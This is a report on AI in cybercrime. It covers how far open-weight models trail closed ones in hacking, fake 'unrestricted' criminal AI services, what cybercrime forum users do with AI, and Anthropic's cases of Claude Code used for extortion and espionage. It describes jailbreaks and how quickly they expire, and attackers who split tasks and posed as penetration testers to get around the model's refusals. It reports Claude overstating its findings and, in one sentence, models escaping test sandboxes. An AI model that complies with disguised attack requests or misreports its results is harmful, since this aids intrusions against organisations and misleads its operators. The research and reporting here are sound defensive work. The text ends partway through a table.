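Training on the test is a plausible explanation for much of this difference, but not the only one. People who run private benchmarks often test Chinese models through other hosting companies rather than the developers' own services, to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured copy may perform worse. The private benchmarks also cover different skills, and include all the tests of general reasoning. Some of the private benchmarks are not entirely private, and the known leaks mostly favoured closed models, which would exaggerate the gap. The true difference is probably less than a factor of two, but it is unlikely to be zero.

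Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard benchmarks, which would put its lag in programming at two months at most. On a private CAISI test that requires rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6, which suggests a lag of more than four months.

Raschka's estimated lag of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release, and 93 days by early December, belongs with the shorter figures. It is based on Artificial Analysis' general index, where K3.1 Pro scored 55. Willison notes that only Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while GPT-6 Astra and two other leading closed models scored 53. That is a strong result for an open-weight model, but a general index doesn't show that K3.1 Pro was two months behind in hacking.

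Scores on the index are also difficult to compare over time. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave the best open-weight models 54 points and GPT-5.5 60. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 in the autumn despite being a much better model than GPT-5.5, so the scale must have changed. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by six points in April and three in the autumn, but a point may not represent the same difference in ability on both scales.

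### Models missing from the comparison

All these estimates leave out any better models that laboratories have finished but not announced. Tech Jack Solutions, summarizing Epoch AI's May estimate, reports this as a reason to think the real lag was more than four months.

Restricted models are a smaller problem, at least when outsiders can test them. Epoch AI's cybersecurity data includes Mythos Preview, which appeared in the same month as GPT-5.5, so counting it adds only a few weeks to GLM-5.3's lag.

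Averages that count only the gaps open-weight models have already closed are also biased, because a lag can't be measured until it ends. If open-weight models take two years to match a new ability of closed models, the averages will omit that gap for those two years. In October, open-weight models had yet to cross the stretch from 160 to 171 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, so the length of that lag was still unknown.

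### Whether the gap is narrowing

In hacking, the gap has probably narrowed since 2025. AISI's internal tests put the open-weight models released between January and September of that year six to ten months behind the frontier, compared with four to seven months for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3's lag of four to five months at release, calculated from Epoch AI's scores, is consistent with this. But AISI tested only two models in 2026, and one of them had a lag on the simulated network that fell within the 2025 range.

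The gap in general ability shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's figure rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, and Raschka's figure for November is lower than both. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek R1 came out, and grew afterwards. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* called K3 the closest that open models had come to the frontier since R1. It also pointed out that DeepSeek had overtaken many American companies by being unusually quick to adopt a new technique, training models to reason at length before they answer, while Moonshot AI had improved on methods that everyone already knew. An early lead in a new technique disappears once others adopt it, so K3's position may be better evidence than R1's of what Chinese developers can repeat.

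Individual releases change the estimated lag a good deal. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were each the best open-weight model for hacking at some point in the summer of 2026. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as GLM-5.2, which was only about ten weeks older, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The estimated lag would have been noticeably longer in early August than in early September.

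If the frontier is moving faster, a steady lag in months can mean a growing gap in ability. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps since it began testing, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but cautioned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. By August, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index. Fasano and colleagues went further and wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after its announcement. That claim is somewhat too strong, since Epoch AI scores GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, though the two models clearly do the same kind of work.

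### What a criminal could run

CAISI switched off the closed models' filters before testing them. This is the right way to measure what the models can do, but ordinary customers get them with the filters on. A criminal who asks Opus 4.8 for an exploit may be refused, while GLM-5.2 never refused such a task in CAISI's tests. If Opus 4.8 refuses, GLM-5.2 is more useful for that task, even though it is months behind in ability.

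The testers also had advantages that most criminals lack. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, and AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for a single simulated attack. Both used software that lets a model issue commands, read the results and try again for hours. Much of that software is free, but someone has to set it up and notice when the model has gone wrong.

The lag is longer for someone with only a gaming computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. That estimate is for general ability and is more than a year old. If it still holds, and if small models trail no further in hacking than in general ability, a criminal working at home in December 2026 could have had a model about as good as the best of December 2025.

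## Fake and overpriced criminal AI services

Many people who pay for an illicit AI tool get something far worse than the models criminals could use for free, because the seller has misdescribed the product or has none. In a study published on 1 December 2026, the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg reported that dark-web sellers were charging $60 to $700 for access to ordinary language models advertised as special hacking AI without restrictions. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) puts ordinary subscriptions at $20 to $50 a month.

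### Inside one service

The best evidence in the study is the leaked source code of one such service. According to Открытые системы's *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (2026), more than 4,000 people had registered and about 200 had paid. The code showed that the service ran an open-weight model from Mistral, which drew its answers from publicly available cybersecurity articles. A system prompt instructed it to act as an AI without limits. The adverts also promised automatic port scanning (checking a computer for open connections) and polymorphic viruses, which change their form to avoid detection. Neither feature existed. According to Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), the service only retold public material.

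The promises would have sounded normal to a buyer. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes sellers advertising models connected to tools that send email, scan websites for weaknesses and check stolen card numbers. The seller could have added port scanning with little effort, since free programs have done it for decades, but evidently found 200 customers without it.

CNews tags its report with the name Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters that Mistral released in September 2023. If the service ran on that model, it was already weak when the model came out. Mistral reported that the model solved about 30% of the 164 programming problems mentioned earlier, while OpenAI had reported 48% for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Anyone still paying for the service at the end of November 2026 would have been at least four years behind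 the public frontier in programming. The study puts the best open-weight models only five to 13 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so most of that four-year lag came from the seller's choice of model. A better model would also have been free to download, but far more expensive to run.

Positive Technologies sells security products, but the usual vendor bias doesn't explain this finding, because it makes the threat look smaller. One leak isn't enough to establish how typical the service was, but the finding fits Rapid7's judgement that some criminal AI services are little more than public models at inflated prices. User counts can also mislead, since only one in 20 of the service's registered users had paid. At the prices quoted for the whole market, 200 single purchases would have brought in between $12,000 and $140,000.

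Some of the more ambitious products do work, but mainly for people who could manage without them. *Threat Zone 2026*, from BI.ZONE, another Russian security company, is based on more than 7,400 posts from underground forums and Telegram channels. Its summary, *Dark AI*, covers tools advertised as automating an entire attack. Most of them use open-source platforms for penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its own network to find weak points. The tools can produce a step-by-step plan, though not always one that works, and an operator who can't interpret the output and carry out the next step by hand is likely to get stuck. BI.ZONE's conclusion that even the most advanced models cannot carry out an attack alone may well be true of what the forums were selling, but it is too broad, since GLM-5.3 later completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks.

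### Borrowed names and missing accounts

The WormGPT name is useful to sellers with nothing new to offer. Ciancaglini and Sancho found it on multiple Telegram channels and several FlowGPT chatbots. They also found a website using a variant of the name that sought investment in a "next-generation unconstrained LLM" and claimed to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors, an average of more than $20,000 each. That total would be at least 250 times what the original WormGPT seems to have received at its two known payment addresses. Ciancaglini and Sancho doubted the figure and were still looking into it, and nobody has shown that the model exists. If the figure is false, it may be meant to convince new investors that others have already checked the project.

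DevilGPT is a milder case. It has a provocative name and an active Telegram presence, but Ciancaglini and Sancho found that it mainly gathers AI tools in one place and doesn't provide an unlocked model. A collection of links may help a beginner, but it adds no capability beyond what the tools already offer.

By 2026 the fraud had spread to mainstream products. Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in obvious scams on cybercrime forums after January, mostly people pretending to resell access to Claude or upgrades to its more expensive Max plans. Forum members also noticed the increase. The timing makes sense because many criminals were starting to use Claude for ordinary programming, and users who quickly reached their usage limits were looking for cheap premium accounts. Other sellers were offering real stolen Claude accounts, which made the fake offers believable. Fake offers also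 took less work, since the seller didn't have to steal an account.

Claremont Graduate University (2025) had already described a growing number of offers that listed capabilities without a demonstration or other evidence. It also warned that "guaranteed" jailbreaks often stop working within days or weeks because providers block them. A buyer whose jailbreak fails after a week may not be able to tell whether the seller was dishonest or unlucky.

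### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how bad goods can drive out good ones. His main example was used cars, where "lemon" is American slang for one that turns out to be faulty. The seller knows whether the car is a lemon but the buyer doesn't, so the buyer will only pay what an average car is worth. At that price, owners of good cars prefer to keep them. The average quality falls, buyers offer even less, and more of the better cars leave the market.

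Criminal AI services suit this argument unusually well. A buyer can't inspect the model on the seller's server, and payments in cryptocurrency are hard to reverse. A cheated buyer can't sue either, since that would mean telling a court about the planned crime. Suppose that sellers offer three kinds of service in equal numbers, all with the same advert:

| What the buyer gets | Monthly value to the buyer | Monthly cost to the seller |
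|---|---|---|
| A recent commercial model, jailbroken | $90 | $50 |
| A small, old model under a new name | $30 | $5 |
| Nothing | $0 | $0 |

The services are worth $40 on average, so a careful buyer will pay no more than that. The seller of the recent model spends $50 per customer and would lose $10 on every sale, so this seller stops selling. The remaining services are worth $15 on average. At that price, the old model still earns its seller $10 a month, and the fraudster earns $15. The best service has disappeared, although buyers would have paid, say, $70 for it if they could have recognised it.

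In this example, sellers stop offering the newest model first because it costs the most to provide. They can keep selling the old one as long as at least one offer in six is genuine, because a sixth of $30 covers its $5 cost. Positive Technologies found a product of this kind, a cheap model disguised as something else.

Real prices haven't fallen as they do in Akerlof's model. In his model, buyers know the average quality of what is on sale, but many beginners apparently believe the adverts, so sellers can keep charging them hundreds of dollars. The better services haven't all disappeared either. Kriminal, for example, ran on Grok and started at $12.99 a month. Akerlof's argument describes a pressure on the market that other forces can counteract.

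Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio of Microsoft Research applied Akerlof's argument to crime in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009). They studied the chat channels where criminals traded stolen card numbers and bank passwords. Cheats, known as rippers, were so common that they acted like a tax on every honest deal. They concluded that the underground economy had two tiers. Criminals with skills and reliable partners avoided the tax by working in closed groups, which left the open channels to beginners and the people who cheated them.

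The paper's title refers to another of its arguments. If someone sells the password to a well-filled bank account for a few dollars, the money is probably very hard to withdraw, or the seller would have taken it. This argument applies less well to AI services, because a bank account can be emptied only once, while the owner of a working jailbreak can both use it and rent it out. But each extra customer makes the provider more likely to notice the jailbreak and block it. Someone with reliable access to a strong model therefore has a reason to share it only with a few trusted people. If many do so, public adverts mostly show the weaker products.

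### Escrow, reputation and free trials

Forum administrators want to limit fraud because traders leave forums where fraud is common. Many forums offer escrow, in which a trusted member holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive, usually for a commission. Some also have arbitration sections, which Matt Wixey of Sophos described in *The scammers who scam scammers on cybercrime forums* (2022). Members post complaints with screenshots and chat logs, and moderators can ban the loser. Wixey wrote that members of three large forums had reported losing more than $2.5 million to one another in a year. That much fraud got past the protections, but victims still thought complaining was worth the trouble.

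Escrow works better for a stolen database than for a chatbot subscription. The buyer can check the database before releasing the money, but a chatbot may work well on the first day and stop a week later, when the provider closes the account it runs on. Sellers can also avoid the forums' rules altogether by selling on Telegram or their own websites.

Sellers in this market have little to lose from a bad reputation because they can easily start again under another name. Rapid7 describes most "GPT" labels as disposable names that sellers use to evade takedowns or regain credibility after a service fails, and some of the products as "scam-of-the-month" services. Positive comments are also easy to fake. Exposure doesn't always hurt sales, either. Xanthorox stayed on the market after researchers disproved its claim to run its own model.

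Free trials are probably buyers' best protection, and they aren't rare. Kriminal had a free tier, and some sellers gave out free samples in 2023. Buyers can use a trial to confirm that a service exists and see whether it refuses requests. They will find it much harder to judge the model's ability, because a beginner who can't write malware usually can't tell good malware from bad either. A seller can therefore satisfy these buyers with a weak uncensored model, which may be why so many adverts emphasise the lack of restrictions and so few offer proof of skill. The seller can also run the trial on a strong model and then move paying customers to a cheaper one.

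These protections worked some of the time. In 2023, Lin and colleagues paid for ten services and received seven, which suggests that open fraud was common then but that most payments still bought something. However, ten purchases are far too few for a reliable fraud rate, and the researchers may have chosen more carefully than a beginner would.

### The effect on the lag

Sellers who deliver nothing add little to the delivered lag. If seven out of ten sellers deliver, a persistent buyer needs about 1.4 purchases on average to get a service, which means spending some extra money and perhaps losing a few weeks. Sellers who disguise an old model add much more, because the customer has a chatbot that answers, may not know what a better one could do, and may keep paying for months. With the leaked service, the delivered lag could be years.

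Fraud can also shorten the lag. A beginner who loses $100 to a fake WormGPT and goes back to an ordinary chatbot will probably end up with a far more capable model, though one that refuses openly criminal requests. The lag remains long mainly for people who insist on a product that promises never to refuse and who can't judge what they receive.

Skilled users can avoid most of these fake and overpriced services. ReliaQuest found that most of the criminals whose discussions it reviewed preferred to get what they could from existing models and tools. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that hackers of all skill levels were using mostly closed models, through ordinary products such as Claude Code and Gemini, based on chat logs they had accidentally left exposed. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, the study behind that report, found that a user's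 existing skill had a large effect on the results. Skilled users may still lose money on a fake Claude account, but they will notice at once and can buy another or sign up themselves.

The number of services on sale is therefore a poor measure of what criminals can do. CNews' *На теневых форумах за год в пять раз выросло число предложений ИИ-инструментов* (November 2026) reported that the security company RED Security had counted about five times as many offers of AI attack tools on underground forums as a year earlier. This may reflect growing demand, but the count would also rise if fraudsters had discovered that advertising AI attracts buyers. One seller can also post many adverts, and many brands can share one model. The 212 services that Lin and colleagues found in 2023 used eight models between them. Herley and Florêncio similarly criticised estimates that measured the underground economy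 by the value of the goods on offer, since rippers can advertise as much as they like.

A count of advertised services also misses private groups that don't advertise. Documented attacks are a better but incomplete guide. Positive Technologies and ITMO collected 55 documented cases of AI use in cyberattacks. In five of them, models acted with little or no human direction. Even those five included lawful searches for software flaws and tests in which a model escaped its isolated environment and broke into real systems.

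## What users of cybercrime forums do with AI

Members of cybercrime forums have talked about AI a great deal since ChatGPT came out, but few describe using it successfully to hack anything. Hughes and colleagues reached this conclusion in a study they published in March 2026 and later extended to July. They did find criminals benefiting from AI, mostly in spam, fake accounts and romance fraud. From January 2026, many forum members also used it for ordinary programming.

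### The Cambridge archive

The study uses CrimeBB, the Cambridge archive of forum posts and chat messages, which covers more than 15 years. Its forums deal with topics from general hacking to account theft, videogame cheating and romance scams. The researchers searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept every thread with at least one matching post. After removing threads from before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, they had 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

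Far fewer of these threads were about AI, since a thread about a new phone model would also match. A program grouped the matching threads into 122 topics, and the researchers identified 11 of those topics as AI-related. None of the 11 gained more than 100 threads in any month.

The researchers chose about 3,200 threads to read closely. They picked 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics, and had an open-weight language model select 2,603 that seemed to be about coding or hacking with AI. The threads the model selected were longer, more detailed and mostly about coding. The researchers write that these threads alone would have given "a wholly misleading characterisation of activity", because the other samples showed more common uses that the model had missed.

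This is a problem for the extension to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. The researchers read 575 threads for it, and the language model had selected 548 of them, so the findings for 2026 probably make AI coding look more common than it was. The extension also added about 77,000 threads in seven months, roughly four times the earlier monthly rate. The paper doesn't explain the increase, which could come from more talk about AI or a change in what the archive collected.

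### Beginners and criminal chatbots

Until late 2024, developers advertised new criminal chatbots on most of the major forums, although discussion of them had been falling since the start of that year. Most threads were requests for free access, speculation about the future of hacking, or excited posts from people who had got a chatbot to talk about something illegal. Users who wanted working code reported that they needed an expert to fix what the chatbots produced. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners using these products to learn hacking or build working tools. WormGPT's developers had admitted that anyone could get similar results from GPT-J, the free model behind it.

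Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, conclude that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity". They examined 163 threads from January to July 2025 on 21 forums, including some used by professional criminals, such as Exploit, XSS and RAMP, which vet their members or require an invitation. They rated 32% of the threads as showing a high level of technical expertise. The threads mentioned 27 criminal AI products, but 21 of those came up only once or twice, and experienced members often dismissed such products as scams or marketing.

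Their sample is small and comes from a search tool belonging to Flare, a company that sells information about cybercrime. The tool returned 12,707 threads, and the researchers discarded nearly all of them, including discussions of AI pornography and automated cryptocurrency trading. Still, two teams reached similar conclusions from different data.

### How long jailbreaks last

Forum members had some early success jailbreaking commercial models. Hughes and colleagues found that, from late 2024, members widely complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a few days to a week. The methods that members shared in 2026 were more elaborate, which suggests that the simple ones had stopped working. Members considered DeepSeek's models easier to jailbreak than American ones. In the study by Dupont and colleagues, members often described Claude as especially resistant.

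Short-lived jailbreaks are a serious inconvenience for anyone who needs a model every day. If each jailbreak lasts seven days and the next takes three days to find, the user has access 70% of the time. If each lasts only three days, the user has access half the time. However, the forum evidence covers only jailbreaks that people shared or discussed. Providers can read the same forums, so a jailbreak kept secret may last longer.

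Many forum members turned to running open-weight models on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because the model never changes. They found these models slower and much less useful than commercial ones. In June 2025 an XSS member told people recommending these models that they would never get "even 1%" of a commercial model's speed, power and depth. That was an exaggeration, and open-weight models have since improved a lot.

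The forum users whom ReliaQuest saw moving to uncensored models in 2026 wanted reliability and control more than the best performance. But Aaron Walton of the security company Expel said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models required considerable expertise and computing power. Both may be right, since a criminal can use Claude to write an ordinary program and keep a weaker local model for requests that Claude refuses.

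### Spam, bots and romance fraud

AI was most useful in schemes that earn very little per attempt and so depend on volume. Some forum members used language models to fill websites that exist only to attract visitors from search engines and show them adverts. Others generated and sold ebooks, or made social media bots seem more human. Many of these schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week, and people still had to edit the text and manage the accounts so that platforms wouldn't penalise or ban them.

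Romance fraudsters used AI in three main ways. Some tried using chatbots to talk to more victims at once, though other forum members warned that a difficult question would expose the chatbot. Others used AI to put more effort into fewer victims. In early 2025 one member described replying with a cloned voice and, when a victim wanted more proof, occasionally making a video call with a false face. Fraudsters also used AI to get past identity checks when setting up fake accounts on large social media sites.

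Wider use of AI partly offset these gains. As more people automated the same schemes, each message or web page earned less, so they had to produce more of them. Search engines began to answer questions with AI summaries, which reduced visits to the websites. Some romance fraudsters complained that potential victims were now getting companionship from chatbots.

The number of threads about a tool doesn't by itself show whether people are using it. Threads about automated articles peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues think this may mean that members had found methods that worked and no longer needed to discuss them. They take a similar decline in threads about criminal chatbots as a sign of failure. The content of the threads supports this distinction, because members described making money from automated articles but hardly ever reported success with criminal chatbots.

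### Claude and the value of experience

In January 2026 forum members began using Claude on a large scale for vibe coding, which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. The number of threads mentioning Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026. This count doesn't depend on the language model's selection, so the increase is probably real. Use in legitimate software companies grew at about the same time, and most of the forum members' work was similar to theirs, consisting of the general programming that any online business needs.

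Experienced programmers got the most out of AI because they could divide a job into small steps, see which part of the code had failed and explain what to change. They mainly used it instead of searching the web for error messages and copying other people's code, though checking the results took up some of the time they saved. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. When a member posted a tutorial on using DeepSeek to hide malware from antivirus software, another replied that a security analyst would be happy to face such easy opponents.

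Hughes and colleagues found no credible accounts of forum members using AI to discover new vulnerabilities or to make malware harder to detect. A common type of post in 2026 came from people who had finished a program with AI's help but couldn't make money from it.

### Ready-made scripts and other people

Hughes and colleagues argue that programming was never the main obstacle for most cybercriminals. Specialists in the underground economy sell access to hacked computers, rent out networks of infected machines or supply fake websites. Scripts are also for sale, and sellers often give them away once they become less effective. A beginner can therefore get a tested program without asking a chatbot for a new one that may not work. The harder jobs are running the business, avoiding bans and turning stolen data into money. If programming takes up a tenth of a criminal's working time and AI halves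 that, the criminal saves only 5% of the total.

RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary from a British security think tank, makes a similar argument about ransomware. The Cl0p group used a single software flaw to steal data relating to more than a thousand victims, then apparently struggled to deal with so many at once. An AI model that found more flaws would not have solved that problem. RUSI expects criminals to change their methods mainly when the old ones stop making money.

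The second part of the explanation is that newcomers join forums for company, reputation and a sense of belonging as well as for instruction, as Hughes and colleagues found. A chatbot can explain a technique but can't meet those social needs. Members complained about AI-written posts, and one said he came to the forum for human interaction. The researchers think even the long threads about criminal chatbots were mostly a shared pastime.

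This explains well why people stay on forums, but it is weaker evidence that chatbots are poor tools for learning to hack, because someone who learned alone with a chatbot might never join a forum and so would not appear in the archive.

### What the archive misses

CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join, so it offers little evidence about closed groups or professional fraud. Leaked messages from one closed group, the ransomware gang Black Basta, provide a partial check. According to RUSI, the gang's members discussed using ChatGPT for phishing, fixing their software and verifying stolen email addresses. These uses are much like those on the open forums. People who use AI successfully may also keep quiet about it, although Hughes and colleagues doubt that this could hide a major change.

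The low monthly topic counts probably understate how much forum members talked about AI. When the researchers checked the counts against six boards devoted to AI, they found that the program had not assigned 43.7% of the threads to any topic. It needed at least ten similar threads to form a topic, so it was most likely to miss new or unusual uses. Close reading made up for some of this.

### The surge in adverts

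Security companies describe a much more active market in 2026. At a conference in June, Cynthia Kaiser of the anti-ransomware company Halcyon reported that underground posts about AI tools rose from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, writes that Halcyon had analysed 4,000 entries, along with 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five markets.

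The December figure is surprisingly low, at fewer than one post for every two sources in a month when WormGPT 4 and several competitors were already on sale. Part of the increase may come from a change in what Halcyon collected or how it classified posts. A single product can also produce many posts, because sellers distribute their products through Telegram bots and advertise in several places in case one disappears. CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026) adds that hacked AI accounts were the largest category on offer.

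The security company Flashpoint reported an even larger number, saying it had tracked more than 22 million illicit discussions involving criminal AI toolkits (Gibson, 2026, *AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream*). The total probably includes many repeated adverts, because Flashpoint also describes "high-density spamming" on the channels where sellers offer these tools, mainly Telegram.

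Sophos is more cautious, saying that only a limited number of criminals were using generative AI in their toolkits and that it had not validated the adverts it saw. One seller offered an updated version of Cobalt Strike, an established attack tool, with a connection to Claude. Sophos thinks such features mostly add convenience and that AI serves as a selling point.

These observations are mostly compatible with the Cambridge study, because adverts can multiply without many people using the products successfully. However, the findings differ somewhat on what was on sale. Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found no serious tools for sale that included a language model, and no market for AI services that would run a criminal operation. In 2026 Sophos found several products advertised as AI-powered, including voice bots for telephone fraud. ReliaQuest saw a forum user ask for help building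 an AI call centre and receive many offers. The later dates explain some of the difference, but the companies also cover professional fraud more closely than the Cambridge archive does. Data from open forums may therefore understate the use of AI in telephone scams and identity fraud.

### Hiring people who know how to use AI

Adverts for AI specialists are better evidence of demand than adverts for tools, because the people posting them are looking for someone to pay or work with. Since 1 January 2026, Sophos has seen more offers to hire AI specialists or partner with them. Some came from forum members already known for recruiting programmers and people skilled at deceiving victims. Hughes and colleagues also found heavy demand for AI skills from January.

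These adverts support the Cambridge researchers' view of skill, since criminals would have little reason to look for an expert if anyone could get good results from a model. Sophos also found forum members asking each other for help with basic setup.

Expert help can cost far more than the model. In a May 2025 thread that Dupont and colleagues collected, a user offered $120 an hour to anyone who could recommend an AI for illegal questions and help set it up. An hour at that rate would have cost more than two months of WormGPT 4, and many uncensored models are free. ReliaQuest found a developer asking $1,500 to more than $8,000 for complete AI products. Advertised prices don't prove that anyone paid them, but these offers suggest that even criminals with access to a model often need help to make it useful.

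### The adoption lag in practice

Adoption lag ends when many criminals use a capability effectively, and no one has measured how many do. Dupont and colleagues use the sociologist Everett Rogers' theory of how innovations spread, which classes the first 2.5% of eventual users as innovators and the next 13.5% as early adopters, so a practice starts to become common after about 16% have adopted it. The researchers placed criminal AI use in the innovator stage in mid-2025. That March, a member of the Exploit forum supported a proposal for a separate AI section, writing "We are lagging behind, comrades", and the forum created one.

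The forum evidence allows rough estimates for three uses of AI:

| Use | When the capability became available | Use on the forums | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles for spam websites | November 2022, with ChatGPT | discussion peaked early; established by mid-2024 | at most about a year and a half |
| Ordinary programming with AI agents | February 2025, with the first version of Claude Code | widespread from January 2026 | about 11 months |
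| Finding new flaws or improving malware | uncertain | no credible accounts by July 2026 | unknown |

The estimated lag before forum members widely used AI for programming depends on the starting date. It is more than three years if counted from 2022, when ChatGPT could already write short scripts, but less than two months if counted from the November 2025 release of Claude Opus 4.5, which is much better at programming. Forum members were barely behind legitimate programmers, so most of the delay seems to come from the time it took for the tools to become good enough for everyday work.

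Forum members may take much longer to adopt AI for hacking, but the Cambridge study ended too soon to tell. GLM-5.2, the first open-weight model to match Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks, came out on 16 June 2026, 24 days before the study's data ends. The lack of success stories up to July provides almost no evidence about what criminals could do with that model after a few months of practice.

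Later reports suggest that use was spreading. In July, researchers told Axios that the barriers to criminal adoption were starting to fall, although many AI-assisted attacks still contained basic mistakes. In November, *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) covered a study that found criminals using AI agents in attack campaigns. Neither report shows how many criminals were using agents this way.

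AI could also shorten the adoption lag by increasing the supply of skilled people. Since mid-2025, forum members have worried more about losing programming work to AI, and in 2026 many reported falling prices and fewer freelance jobs. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) describes similar fears among people who write malware and scripts for others. Hughes and colleagues think that layoffs and a weak job market could push experienced developers into fraud and cybercrime, and that this may prove to be AI's most important effect on crime. These developers would already have skills that most beginners lack. So far the forums show this anxiety but not a large movement of programmers into crime.

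## Attackers who use frontier models directly

In June 2025, seven months before forum members began using Claude for ordinary programming, Anthropic caught a criminal using it to break into organisations and blackmail them. The attacker used Claude Code, an agent that writes programs and runs commands on its user's computer. Anyone could subscribe to it, so the attacker didn't need an underground seller. Attackers with this kind of access have little or no model lag. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies whose models they used.

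### Extortion with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The attacker, whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002, used Claude Code to scan thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collect passwords, move through victims' networks and decide which files to copy. When attempts to hide a tool from security software failed, Claude suggested other ways to disguise it.

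This attacker threatened to publish victims' files instead of encrypting them, which is the usual ransomware method. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to work out a suitable ransom, then wrote each victim a note citing the victim's financial figures and the regulations that applied to it. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a detector for similar activity. It doesn't report whether any victim paid.

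Anthropic doesn't name the model either, but Claude Code was running on the Claude 4 models by then. Those had come out on 22 May, so the attacker's model was probably only weeks old. Claude Code had been available for about four months. The attacker had given it a long file of instructions on preferred methods, and so was probably not a beginner.

A ransomware seller based in the UK seems to have been much less skilled. Anthropic judged that this seller couldn't have written the encryption, or the code for avoiding detection, without Claude. Yet the seller had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025, asking $400 to $1,200 per package. Hughes and colleagues found that beginners got little from AI, and this case is an exception. But Anthropic doesn't give the number of customers or victims, so outsiders don't know whether the ransomware did any damage.

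Some attackers could use Claude's code almost immediately. A Russian-speaking developer with a good knowledge of Windows used Claude to write malware, and samples appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude producing the code. The uploads came from Russia, Ukraine and the UK. That may mean victims had already received the malware, though developers also upload their own programs to see whether antivirus software detects them.

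### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes to GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

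The group built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to be security staff testing a client's defences. A person gave the framework a target. Claude then mapped the network, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested an exploit. After a person approved the attack, Claude broke in, collected passwords, tried them on other systems and sorted the data by its value to an intelligence service. A person then decided what to take. Most of the tools were free penetration-testing programs.

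In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the whole campaign. It inferred this from the number, speed and pattern of requests, so the figure measures the amount of work Claude did, not its difficulty. People built the framework, chose the targets and made the main decisions.

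Claude also often overstated its findings, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret discoveries. The operators lost time checking its claims. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them and notified victims and the authorities. By then the group had apparently given other teams access to some networks. Closing a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network, so some intrusions may have continued.

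Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asked why the models would cooperate so much more with attackers than with everyone else. Other researchers compared the campaign to Metasploit, a free toolkit that has automated parts of hacking for decades. The article also questioned whether so much automation was useful if so few attacks succeeded. The researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which first said that Claude made thousands of requests per second. Claude had actually made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

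The missing indicators are the most serious of these problems, because without them outsiders could not check that the intrusions had happened. The group had hidden the purpose of its requests, which partly answers Tentler's question. The low success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how a human team would have done against the same 30 targets. Even an attack that usually fails can be worthwhile if it takes only a few minutes of a person's time.

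### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time, Anthropic published indicators for several of them. The table shows the main hacking cases.

| Attacker | Aim | Targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian | espionage | more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | email from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 national identity records |
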